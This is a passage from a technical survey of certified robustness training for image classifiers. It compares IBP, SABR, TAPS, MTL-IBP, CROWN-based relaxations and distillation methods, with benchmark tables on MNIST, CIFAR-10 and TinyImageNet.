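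IBP-R's loss is not expressive, because raising $\rho$ doesn't turn it into the IBP loss. De Palma and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that expressiveness matters more than the exact formula, and the similar results of SABR and the three mixtures after careful tuning support this. IBP-R is a partial counterexample, because its certified accuracy was within two percentage points of those methods at $\varepsilon=2/255$, though more than seven points lower at $8/255$. Some of the larger gap may come from IBP-R's much smaller network.

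### Compared with a search in a hidden layer

The methods differ in where they search and in which layers they push towards tight bounds.

| Method | Where the search runs | Layers under pressure | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | Zonotope after the frozen layers | The next layer to be frozen | Radius, penalty and learning rate for each stage |
| TAPS | IBP box at the cut | All, but mainly those before the cut | Position of the cut, weight of the TAPS gradient |
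| SABR | Perturbation ball | All, over the small box | $\lambda$ |
| CC-IBP, MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP | Perturbation ball, sometimes enlarged | All, over the whole ball | $\alpha$ |
| IBP-R | Enlarged ball | All, through their unstable ReLUs | Attack radius, $\rho$ |

Unlike a latent search, a search on the input has the clear advantage of giving a true lower bound on the worst-case loss, as long as the attack stays inside the ball. An expressive loss then always lies in the same interval as the worst-case loss it estimates.

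TAPS gives finer control over the layers than SABR and the mixtures do. Moving the cut in TAPS weakens the regularization mainly in the later layers, while lowering $\lambda$ or $\alpha$ weakens it across the whole network. The advantage of SABR and the mixtures is that they replace the choice of layer with a single number.

That number still has to be tuned carefully. When De Palma and colleagues lowered SABR's $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 0.01 and strengthened the penalty on the weights, certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, rose from 20.46% to 25.85%. They also found Exp-IBP much more sensitive to $\alpha$ than the other two mixtures in some settings.

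For each batch, SABR and the mixtures need one input attack and one IBP calculation. The attack runs through the whole network, but only once per image, whereas TAPS runs a separate search through the later layers for every wrong class. COLT must also build new zonotopes for every batch.

De Palma and colleagues compared attacks for training with MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10. At $\varepsilon=2/255$, using the clean image in place of an attack point took about 2.6 hours and gave 36.09% certified accuracy. A one-step attack took 3.0 hours and gave 62.67%, while an eight-step attack took 4.9 hours and gave 63.24%. The version without an attack had the lowest certified accuracy even though they raised its $\alpha$ to make the network easier to verify. At $8/255$, the one-step attack did slightly better than eight steps, and leaving out the attack lowered accuracy by less than two points.

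## Why does an unsound loss first help and then hurt?

An unsound loss helps at first because it penalises a network less for the looseness of IBP bounds, leaving it freer to fit the images. If the penalty becomes too weak, the network still withstands attacks, but a verifier can no longer prove much about it. SABR's $\lambda$, MTL-IBP's $\alpha$, and the cut and gradient weight in TAPS all adjust this penalty. Certified accuracy usually peaks between plain IBP training and training with no IBP.

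### How boxes grow

IBP takes absolute values at every layer, so at every layer it ignores contributions that would cancel. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, calculate what this costs in networks without ReLUs, where the exact answer is easy to find. If the vector $r$ holds the input radii, the smallest box that contains the outputs of two layers and the IBP box have radii

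$$r_{exact}=|W_2W_1|\,r,\qquad r_{IBP}=|W_2|\,|W_1|\,r.$$

Suppose both layers have the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and every input radius is $\varepsilon$. The product $W_2W_1$ is twice the identity matrix, so each output depends on one input and has radius $2\varepsilon$. IBP gives $4\varepsilon$ because it adds the sizes of contributions that actually cancel. The ratio of the IBP radius to the exact radius doubles with every two layers, so after six such layers the exact radius is $8\varepsilon$ and the IBP radius is $64\varepsilon$.

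ReLUs add a different effect, which depends on the size of the box. If a ReLU's input box is centred at −0.5 with a radius of 0.4, the input stays negative and the output is exactly 0. Increasing the radius to 0.6 lets the input reach 0.1, so the output can range from 0 to 0.1. Müller and colleagues prove more generally that if box centres are more often negative than positive at every distance from zero, the average output radius grows more than proportionally with the input radius. Trained networks tend to roughly meet this condition because more of their ReLUs are off than on.

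In one case that they solve exactly, the centres lie between −1 and 1 and are evenly spread on each side of zero. If three quarters of them are negative, an input radius $r$ of at most 1 gives an average output radius of

$$\frac{r}{4}+\frac{r^2}{8}.$$

This is 0.026 for $r=0.1$ and 0.375 for $r=1$, so making the input box ten times as wide makes the output box about 14 times as wide, and the next ReLU layer can increase that ratio further. Shrinking the input box to $\lambda$ times its width, as SABR does, therefore shrinks the output box to less than $\lambda$ times its width. In networks trained with SABR or IBP, Müller and colleagues found that the loss computed from the box grew roughly exponentially with the box's size. In a PGD-trained network it grew only slightly faster than linearly, which they attributed to the large share of unstable ReLUs.

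For a linear layer, the growth factor of a neuron is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Müller and colleagues say that most layers have factors between 10 and 100, but their measurements on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=2/255$ are often lower. In the SABR network, the first five layers average less than 6. Multiplying the averages of all seven layers gives about 170,000 for the SABR network and 350 million for the PGD network. These products are rough because they leave out the ReLUs. The IBP network has a higher product than the SABR network, about 19 million, but nearly three quarters of the IBP network's ReLUs stay off throughout the perturbation ball and pass on no radius.

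### What a sound loss penalises

The IBP bound on a wrong class's lead is roughly the lead at the centre of the ball plus the radius of the output box. When the bound is well above zero, the cross-entropy loss is close to the bound itself, so shrinking the radius by 1 lowers the loss about as much as reducing the lead at the centre by 1. A network can be robust and still have a high IBP loss because its boxes are wide. Training will then over-regularise the network, changing it in ways that robustness doesn't require.

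Removing cancellation is one way to narrow the boxes. For two linear layers, Mao and colleagues show that IBP is exact only if, for each input-output pair, the contributions through all the hidden neurons have the same sign. This condition is very restrictive when no weight is zero. If the combined matrix is 10 by 10, only 19 of its 100 entries can have freely chosen signs, and these determine the rest. Mao and colleagues also found that IBP training makes the bounds of ReLU networks almost exact, while unsound IBP-based losses tighten them less and perform better. Robustness therefore does not require very tight IBP bounds.

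Another way is to switch ReLUs off. Müller and colleagues counted ReLU states on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=2/255$, using IBP bounds to decide which ReLUs were stable.

| Training | On at the clean image | On throughout the ball | Off throughout the ball | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 25.6% | 73.2% | 1.18% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 34.3% | 62.0% | 3.67% |
| PGD | 36.5% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 65.5% |

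The SABR network has almost as many active ReLUs on the clean image as the PGD network, but only about one eighteenth as many unstable ones. The PGD network's figure of 65.5% is an upper estimate of its true share of unstable ReLUs, because IBP bounds are loose on a PGD-trained network.

The first column may not be a reliable measure of how much of its capacity each network uses. *CTBENCH*, by Mao and colleagues, reports that on MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.1$, the TAPS and MTL-IBP networks switched off more neurons than the IBP network but had better natural and certified accuracy.

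A more direct test compares the directions in which different losses move the weights. For one IBP network and one SABR network with $\lambda=0.05$, Müller and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradient of the training loss and that of the ordinary loss. The similarity is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. On clean images it was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR, and on adversarial images it was 0.80 and 0.91. A step that lowers the SABR loss is therefore more likely to improve accuracy than one that lowers the IBP loss. However, each loss was measured on the network trained with it, so part of the difference may come from the networks.

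### Why not use a tighter bound?

Tighter sound bounds have often produced worse networks in practice, even though they might be expected to help by reducing over-regularisation while never underestimating the worst case. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compared IBP with four other relaxations. DeepZ is the zonotope described earlier. CROWN puts a line above each unstable ReLU and one of two possible lines below it, whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. CROWN-IBP uses IBP bounds, which take little compute, for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output. hBox treats linear layers exactly but unstable ReLUs as IBP does.

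They measured each relaxation's tightness on one ordinarily trained network by plotting the share of images the relaxation could certify at each radius and calculating the area under the curve. They then trained new networks with each relaxation and used the same relaxation to certify them.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST, $\varepsilon=0.3$ | Certified, CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon=8/255$ |
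|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

IBP came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and network tested. The exception was a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, where CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% and IBP 40.4%.

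If one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, it certifies every image that the looser one certifies, so the best network for the looser relaxation would do at least as well under the tighter one. A perfect optimiser would therefore never lose by switching to the tighter relaxation, so gradient descent must be failing to find good weights. Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons for this failure, which they call continuity and sensitivity.

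A relaxation is discontinuous if a tiny change in a weight can make its bounds jump. One example has an input $x$ between −1 and 1, one weight $w$, and the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1$. For $w$ between −1 and 1, the lowest possible output is 1. CROWN gives this bound correctly when $w\le0$, but when $w$ is above 0 it uses a different line to bound the ReLU from below, and the bound on the output becomes $w$. A step from $w=-0.01$ to $w=0.01$ therefore drops the bound from 1 to 0.01, even though the gradient before the step is zero.

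The hBox example is worse for training. Take the difference of two identical neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)$, which is always 0. While the ReLUs are unstable, hBox bounds them independently and gives a lower bound of $-1-w$. At $w=1$ they become stable and always on, and the bound jumps from nearly −2 to the correct 0. The bound is also 0 at $w=-1$, where the ReLUs are off. Gradient steps that raise the bound always move $w$ towards −1, so training would turn the neurons off and never reach the equally good bound at $w=1$.

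Sensitivity describes how complicated a bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights along a line by an amount $\delta$. IBP bounds are piecewise linear in $\delta$, which gives a sensitivity of 1. A zonotope's ReLU rule contains the slope $u/(u-l)$, whose numerator and denominator both change with $\delta$. The next layer adds many of these fractions with different denominators, so the degrees of the polynomials multiply. For a network with two ReLU layers of 100 neurons each, their formula gives upper limits on the degree of 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN, and 20,100 for CROWN-IBP. Even a function of much lower degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

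The two properties explain IBP's lead better than they explain the ranking of the other methods. CROWN-IBP has both faults and DeepZ has only one, yet CROWN-IBP did better in all six comparisons. The severity of each fault may matter more than whether a method has it, and Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects exactly.

Their most controlled evidence comes from deliberately degrading IBP. One version widened the bounds before every ReLU by a fixed amount $\omega$. Another varied the widening between 0 and $\omega$ in a sawtooth pattern, so the bounds were never looser than in the first version but jumped repeatedly. With $\omega=1$, the fixed version certified 80.0% of MNIST images. The sawtooth version certified 81.8% when the jumps were rare and 57.0% when they were a thousand times as frequent, so discontinuity alone can greatly reduce certified accuracy.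 Looseness also matters, since the fixed version fell to 45.4% at $\omega=3$.

Attempts to repair the tighter relaxations did not produce one that beat IBP. For example, keeping CROWN's lower line fixed removes one kind of jump but creates another, and removing that one makes the bound much looser.

COLT uses zonotopes too, but it sends no gradient back through them, which probably spares it much of this difficulty.

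### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, leave the relaxation alone and smooth the loss. They add small, normally distributed random changes to the weights and train on the average loss:

$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim\mathcal N(\theta,\sigma^2I)}\,L(\theta').$$

Averaging the loss over random changes turns a jump into a slope that gradient descent can follow. The smoothed loss is provably continuous and has derivatives of every order, provided the original loss doesn't grow too fast. The result is sensitive to the size of the random changes, $\sigma$. On a small network, $\sigma=10^{-6}$ left a bad local minimum in place, $5\cdot10^{-5}$ removed it, and $5\cdot10^{-4}$ made the loss almost flat.

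Nobody can calculate the average exactly, so their first method estimates its slope by evaluating the loss at pairs of opposite random changes. They tested it on a three-layer network with DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN. They certified every network with the same complete verifier, which removes a weakness of the earlier comparison, where each network's verifier was only as tight as its training bound.

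| Certified accuracy | IBP, ordinary gradient | DeepPoly, ordinary gradient | IBP, smoothed | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

Among the results with smoothing, the tighter relaxation performs best in every row, as the explanation by continuity and sensitivity predicts. But it beats IBP training without smoothing only at the two smaller radii. Smoothing also makes IBP worse, so the rough slope estimate harms training to some extent.

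A version that needs less computation averages the gradients at two randomly changed copies of the weights. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at $\varepsilon=2/255$, it raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 53.16% to 54.91%, compared with 53.81% for MTL-IBP. Even without smoothing, DeepPoly was almost eight points ahead of IBP, which reached 45.36%. The paradox therefore does not always hold, at least at small radii. Balauca and colleagues could not test the seven-layer network on which the best results depend, because DeepPoly requires too much computation there. Their best result with a wider five-layer network was 59.34%, while MTL-IBP reaches 64.41% on the seven-layer network in *CTBENCH*.

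Unsound losses keep IBP's easily optimised bounds but apply them to a smaller box, to fewer layers, or with a smaller weight. A test by Müller and colleagues suggests that the choice of IBP still matters. When they replaced IBP with CROWN-IBP inside SABR's small box, on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=2/255$, natural accuracy hardly changed, but certified accuracy on the first 1,000 test images fell from 61.0% to 56.7%.

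### Robust or merely undecided

For TAPS, Mao and colleagues varied the penalty directly by changing the weight of the latent-search loss gradient relative to the IBP loss gradient. They used MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.3$. A star marks networks that they tested on only part of the test set, within a two-day limit.

| Weight on the TAPS gradient | Natural | Adversarial | Certified | Seconds per image |
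|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP loss alone | 97.6% | 93.37% | 93.15% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 97.86% | 93.80% | 93.36% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 98.25% | 94.43% | 93.02% | 15.7 |
| 15* | 98.53% | 95.00% | 91.55% | 42.8 |
| 20* | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% | 73.7 |
| TAPS gradient only* | 98.0% | 94.00% | 45.00% | 569.7 |
| TAPS loss alone* | 98.5% | 94.5% | 17.5% | 817.1 |

Going from IBP alone to a weight of 5 adds only 0.47 points of certified accuracy, or 47 images. This gain is probably real, since three repeats of the TAPS training had a standard deviation of 0.02 points. The harm from raising the weight further is much larger. Between weights 5 and 15, certified accuracy falls by two points while adversarial accuracy still rises by one.

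In the last row, the network answered 98.5% of the images correctly, and attacks broke 4%, leaving 94.5%. The verifier proved 17.5% robust, so 77% are undecided, with neither a counterexample nor a proof. The attack was strong, combining PGD with five restarts of 200 steps each and a branch-and-bound search lasting up to 1,000 seconds. Many of the undecided images may well be robust, but nobody knows how many. The average of 817 seconds per image suggests that most runs hit the time limit. At that rate, two days cover only about 210 images, so the 17.5% is a rough figure.

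The latent-search loss falls as soon as the search stops finding bad points, even if no one can prove that there are none. The IBP loss also depends on the width of the boxes, so lowering it tends to narrow them. Narrower boxes tend to leave fewer unstable ReLUs for a verifier to split into cases. Without the IBP loss, little in the training keeps the number of these cases manageable.

PGD training is the extreme case. In *CTBENCH*, a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network has 72.41% adversarial accuracy at $\varepsilon=2/255$, higher than with any of the certified training methods, but the benchmark lists its certified accuracy as approximately zero.

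| Training | Adversarial | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11 points |
| SABR | 65.56% | 63.61% | 1.95 points |
| MTL-IBP | 67.69% | 64.41% | 3.28 points |
| PGD | 72.41% | about 0% | about 72 points |

The zero comes from ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. A verifier that could certify a fifth of all images in that time would still fail on all ten about one time in nine. The true figure is surely low, but it may not be zero.

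Higher adversarial accuracy doesn't guarantee higher certified accuracy, even between two methods designed for certification. Müller and colleagues ran the same verifier on published COLT and SABR networks at $\varepsilon=2/255$. COLT had slightly higher adversarial accuracy than SABR (66.17% vs. 65.76%) but lower certified accuracy (61.02% vs. 62.57%).

### The verdict depends on the verifier

How far training can weaken the penalty depends on which verifier certifies the network. Mao and colleagues trained TAPS networks on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=2/255$, varying the number of ReLU layers in the searched part. They certified each network with both IBP and MN-BaB, a complete verifier that uses branch and bound. With no ReLU layers in the searched part, TAPS is the same as IBP training.

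| ReLU layers in the searched part | Certified by IBP | Certified by MN-BaB | Adversarial | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.54% | 56.14% | 56.32% | 67.27% |
| 1 | 41.86% | 57.48% | 57.78% | 70.10% |
| 2 | 40.24% | 57.39% | 57.83% | 70.74% |
| 3 | 34.41% | 58.23% | 58.89% | 71.88% |
| 4 | 31.88% | 59.47% | 60.38% | 72.45% |
| 5 | 24.36% | 61.56% | 63.00% | 75.09% |
| 6 | 24.90% | 61.11% | 62.73% | 75.40% |

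The network with five searched layers is provably robust on 61.56% of the test images, but IBP can prove this for only 24.36%. The weights are the same in both tests, so IBP fails on the difference, about 37% of the images, only because its bounds are too loose. The gap is even wider for one TAPS network on MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.1$, where MN-BaB certified 98.03% of images and IBP certified 4.75%.

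The two verifiers also rank the networks in nearly opposite orders. The IBP-trained network scores highest under IBP but lowest under MN-BaB. To anyone who can only run IBP at test time, every step away from IBP training appears to make the network worse.

Müller and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied $\lambda$ in SABR from 1 down to 0.0125. Natural and adversarial accuracy rose as the box shrank. At $\lambda=1$, IBP, DeepPoly and MN-BaB gave similar certified accuracy. As $\lambda$ fell, certified accuracy dropped quickly with IBP. With DeepPoly it dropped later, but it did not rise even though the networks were more accurate. It rose before falling only with MN-BaB. The trends were stronger in a narrower network, which has less capacity to spare for the penalty.

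Kaulen and colleagues tuned their settings using a proxy, the share of images that IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN could certify. This search could miss weakly penalised networks that only a complete verifier can certify. Even so, it found settings that beat nearly all the published ones, so the drawback can't be severe.

Giving the verifier more time seems to matter less than using a better verifier. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100, the set of best trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy stayed the same. They had restricted their search to networks with reasonable accuracy on both measures, so this result doesn't apply to a network like the one trained on the TAPS loss alone.

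### Less room at larger radii

The split-position experiment has a different outcome at $\varepsilon=8/255$. Including one ReLU layer in the searched part raises certified accuracy from 34.60% to 35.10%. Adding a second lowers it to 33.12%, and it stays at or below 34.44% with three to six layers.

Adversarial accuracy also falls, from 35.29% to 33.54% between one searched layer and two, and it stays within one point of certified accuracy throughout, so the drop is not mainly a failure to prove robustness. Mao and colleagues suspect that training itself fails. If it worked, the network trained with a given cut should do best against latent attacks at that cut. But the network trained with one searched layer did best at every cut.

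*CTBENCH* reports a broader version of this result. Mao and colleagues compared networks' certified accuracy with the tightness of their IBP bounds, which they use to measure the penalty's strength. At small radii, looser bounds always went with higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had very loose bounds. At large radii, the bounds were much tighter overall, and the network with the loosest bounds was not necessarily the best. At these radii, a strong penalty may even help against attacks. On MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.3$, their TAPS network reached 94.66% adversarial accuracy, compared with 93.83% for PGD training, although a more advanced form of adversarial training reached 95.02%.

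Careful tuning narrows the differences further. At $8/255$, Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP and CROWN-IBP gave the best trade-offs when natural accuracy mattered most, while SABR and MTL-IBP were better for high certified accuracy. IBP improved partly because the ordinary loss on clean images was given more weight, which weakens the penalty without searching for adversarial points.

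## How much accuracy, provable robustness and compute does it buy?

On CIFAR-10, the best methods that combine a search with a bound certify eight to ten percentage points more test images than IBP at $\varepsilon=2/255$, but less than one point more at $8/255$. They also raise natural accuracy, to about 80% at the smaller radius and 54% at the larger. Ordinary training of the same standard seven-layer convolutional network reaches 91.27% natural accuracy. The highest scores now come from methods that search at the input, so the benchmarks provide little evidence that searching a hidden layer is worth the extra computation.

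### The scores as first published

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results from the papers that introduced each method. The IBP row comes from *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which improved IBP's initialisation and regularisation. These figures are dated, since later tuning has changed nearly all of them.

| Method | Natural, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Natural, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
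|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84% | 52.85% | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| COLT | 78.4% | 60.5% | 51.7% | 27.5% |
| SABR | 79.24% | 62.84% | 52.38% | 35.13% |
| TAPS | 75.09% | 61.56% | 49.76% | 35.10% |
| STAPS | 79.76% | 62.98% | 52.82% | 34.65% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% | 63.24% | 53.35% | 35.44% |

At $2/255$, every other method's certified accuracy is at least 7.6 points higher than IBP's. At $8/255$, COLT's is 7.5 points lower than IBP's, and the rest are within half a point of it. The remaining gain over IBP at this larger radius is in natural accuracy, by up to 4.4 points.

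The rows are not strictly comparable because COLT used a smaller network and the papers used different verifiers. In the TAPS experiments on where to cut the network, a complete verifier certified 2.6 points more than IBP did on the same IBP-trained network, so a weaker verifier could account for part of IBP's deficit at $2/255$.

SortNet, a different kind of network from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), led at $8/255$ with 54.84% natural and 40.39% certified accuracy. Its layers ensure that no output score can change by more than the largest change to any input value. If the correct class leads by more than $2\varepsilon$, no permitted change can alter the prediction, and one ordinary forward pass is enough to prove it. At $2/255$, however, SortNet's certified accuracy was only 56.94%.

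Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability, but it does worse against this kind of perturbation. Mao and colleagues list best certified accuracies of 51.98% at $2/255$ and 14.57% at $8/255$ for a recent version.

### What equal tuning changed

For *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues put the main methods into one library and gave each the same network, random seed and verifier, which could run for up to 1,000 seconds per image. They tuned every method by grid search, including settings that earlier papers had often not tuned, such as the penalty on large weights and the share of the loss from clean images.

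*CTBENCH* also corrects a common fault in how batch normalisation is implemented. Batch normalisation rescales activations using the average and spread of the current batch. Some earlier code changed these statistics several times within one training step, so the clean loss and the robust loss came from slightly different networks. *CTBENCH* sets them once per batch.

In one case, tuning seems to have mattered more than the new code. IBP's published certified accuracy on MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.3$ was 93.10%. The new code with the old settings gave 93.18%, and tuning raised this to 93.80%. Mao and colleagues warn that the two effects can't be fully separated, because some of the settings could be tuned only with the corrected code.

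Better baselines shrank the newer methods' lead. At $2/255$, MTL-IBP's advantage over IBP in certified accuracy fell from 10.4 points to 8.4. At $8/255$, it fell from 0.47 points to 0.13 points, which is 13 test images. On MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.3$, the best method's lead fell from 0.52 points to 0.15.

The methods also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.3$, six differently trained networks were all certified on 9,180 of the 10,000 test images, and none was certified on 452. If their failures had been independent, these numbers would have been about 6,816 and zero. The choice of method affected the outcome for only the other 368 images.

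Searching in a hidden layer gives mixed results. TAPS had the highest certified accuracy on MNIST at both radii, but by no more than 0.05 points. On CIFAR-10 at $2/255$ it certified 61.27%, less than SABR, STAPS or MTL-IBP. STAPS adds a hidden-layer search to SABR's small box, so comparing the two is a fairly direct test of what the search contributes. STAPS certified 0.6 points more than SABR at $2/255$ and 0.2 points less at $8/255$, with lower natural accuracy both times. On TinyImageNet at $\varepsilon=1/255$, STAPS certified 22.31% and SABR 20.96%, but MTL-IBP certified 27.73% without a hidden-layer search.

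### Comparing whole trade-off curves

A method's natural and certified accuracies depend on how it is tuned, because a setting that lowers natural accuracy may raise certified accuracy. *CTBENCH* tuned for certified accuracy. At $2/255$, SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP all improved on their published certified accuracies but lost 1.3 to 2.7 points of natural accuracy.

Kaulen and colleagues compared the curves of best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. A network is on a method's curve if no other network trained with that method does at least as well on both accuracies and better on one. For each method, they trained 300 networks per dataset and radius, in three runs of 100. An optimiser used the results so far to choose the next learning rate, training phase lengths, training radius and attack together. They ranked the networks using fast bounds,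 then ran α,β-CROWN on those along the curve, testing only one from each group with near-identical results.

The next table compares CIFAR-10 results from *CTBENCH* with points from these curves. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues list two points per method, and the table uses the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Method | *CTBENCH*, 2/255 | Kaulen and colleagues, 2/255 | *CTBENCH*, 8/255 | Kaulen and colleagues, 8/255 |
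|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| TAPS | 74.44 / 61.27 | not tested | 49.96 / 35.25 | not tested |
| STAPS | 77.05 / 64.21 | not tested | 51.49 / 35.11 | not tested |

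CROWN-IBP, which runs no attack during training, improved most. At $2/255$ it now certifies almost as many images as TAPS did in *CTBENCH* and has higher natural accuracy. TAPS might also improve with this much tuning, but Kaulen and colleagues left it out.

*CTBENCH* concludes that the field has advanced less than its papers claimed, especially at larger radii. The results support this at $8/255$, where the four methods' best certified accuracies are within a point of each other. On MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.3$, plain IBP reached 94.00%, slightly above every result in *CTBENCH*. The advance is real at small radii. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy grew from 8.2 points in the original papers to 9.1 in *CTBENCH*.

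SABR is stronger on natural accuracy and MTL-IBP on certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, SABR reaches 42.10% natural and 27.42% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP reaches 39.75% and 30.67%. The pattern is weaker on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$. One SABR result there is 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy, but MTL-IBP leads by only 0.10 points at the end of the trade-off curve where certified accuracy is highest. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences under 0.5 points as noise, because repeated training runs varied by up to that much.

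All these scores probably overestimate performance on new images, because researchers in this field usually tune on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues also did this to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The new curves were worse than the originals for every method at $2/255$, and almost always worse at $8/255$. Training on fewer images could explain some of the drop.

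### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks have much better natural accuracy than certified ones, and the two distillation methods from 2026 try to transfer some of that accuracy to the network to be certified. This network, the student, has the same architecture as its adversarially trained teacher.

De Palma has the student imitate the teacher's features, which are the activations just before the last linear layer. The method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss:

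$$\beta\sum_k\max\big\{(\underline h_k-t_k)^2,\;(\overline h_k-t_k)^2\big\}.$$

Here $t_k$ is the teacher's feature on the clean image. The interval $[\underline h_k, \overline h_k]$ mixes the student's feature at the attack point with its IBP bounds, using the same weight $\alpha$ as CC-IBP. Suppose the teacher's feature is 2, the student's feature at the attack point is 1.5, and the IBP bounds are 0 and 6. With $\alpha=0.1$, the interval runs from 1.35 to 1.95, and the feature adds 0.42 to the sum. With $\alpha=0.5$, it runs from 0.75 to 3.75 and the feature adds 3.06, mostly because the IBP bounds are wide.

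De Palma trained each network six times with the penalty and six times without it. The table gives average natural and certified accuracies.

| Dataset and radius | CC-IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 35.05 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41 / 13.56 | 28.62 / 14.12 |

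This is good evidence, because both columns use the same code and the confidence intervals are narrow. Only the gain in certified accuracy at $8/255$ is small enough to be due to chance. The student is also easier to verify than its teacher. At $2/255$, a verifier certified one teacher on 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images and its student on 64.4%.

AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compares class probabilities instead of features. Its loss is

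$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{teacher}(x)\,\|\,P_{student}(x_{adv})\big)+\alpha L_{IBP},$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The student should give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. This puts a limit on how confident the student has to be. If the teacher gives the right class 90% and a rival 10%, the ideal gap between the student's two scores is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Cross-entropy at an attack point has no such target and always rewards a larger gap.

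AD-CERT reached 79.21% natural and 65.08% certified accuracy at radius $2/255$, and 53.69% and 35.84% at $8/255$. Over three training runs at the larger radius, its certified accuracy averaged 35.78%, compared with 35.05% for MTL-IBP. Some of that gain seems to come from the teacher's robustness, because certified accuracy was only 35.37% with an ordinarily trained teacher.

In a direct comparison in the same work, AD-CERT certified 65.20% at $2/255$ and CC-Dist 59.80%. This doesn't look like a fair test, because De Palma's own CC-Dist networks averaged 64.43%. The two sets of CC-Dist experiments used the same IBP weight and weight penalty and differed mainly in the teacher, so the choice of teacher, which is not part of the method itself, may account for the gap of almost five points between them.

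### The best current figures

These are the highest certified accuracies in the studies above, each with an alternative that gives up some certified accuracy for better natural accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Highest certified accuracy | Its natural accuracy | Alternative (natural / certified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.00%, IBP tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 98.52% | 98.85 / 93.98, AD-CERT |
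| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.08%, AD-CERT | 79.21% | 81.96 / 64.11, SABR tuned by Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, ReLU networks | 35.84%, AD-CERT | 53.69% | 56.06 / 34.26, SABR tuned by Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, any network | 40.39%, SortNet | 54.84% | none |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 30.67%, MTL-IBP tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 39.75% | 43.86 / 27.61, CC-Dist |

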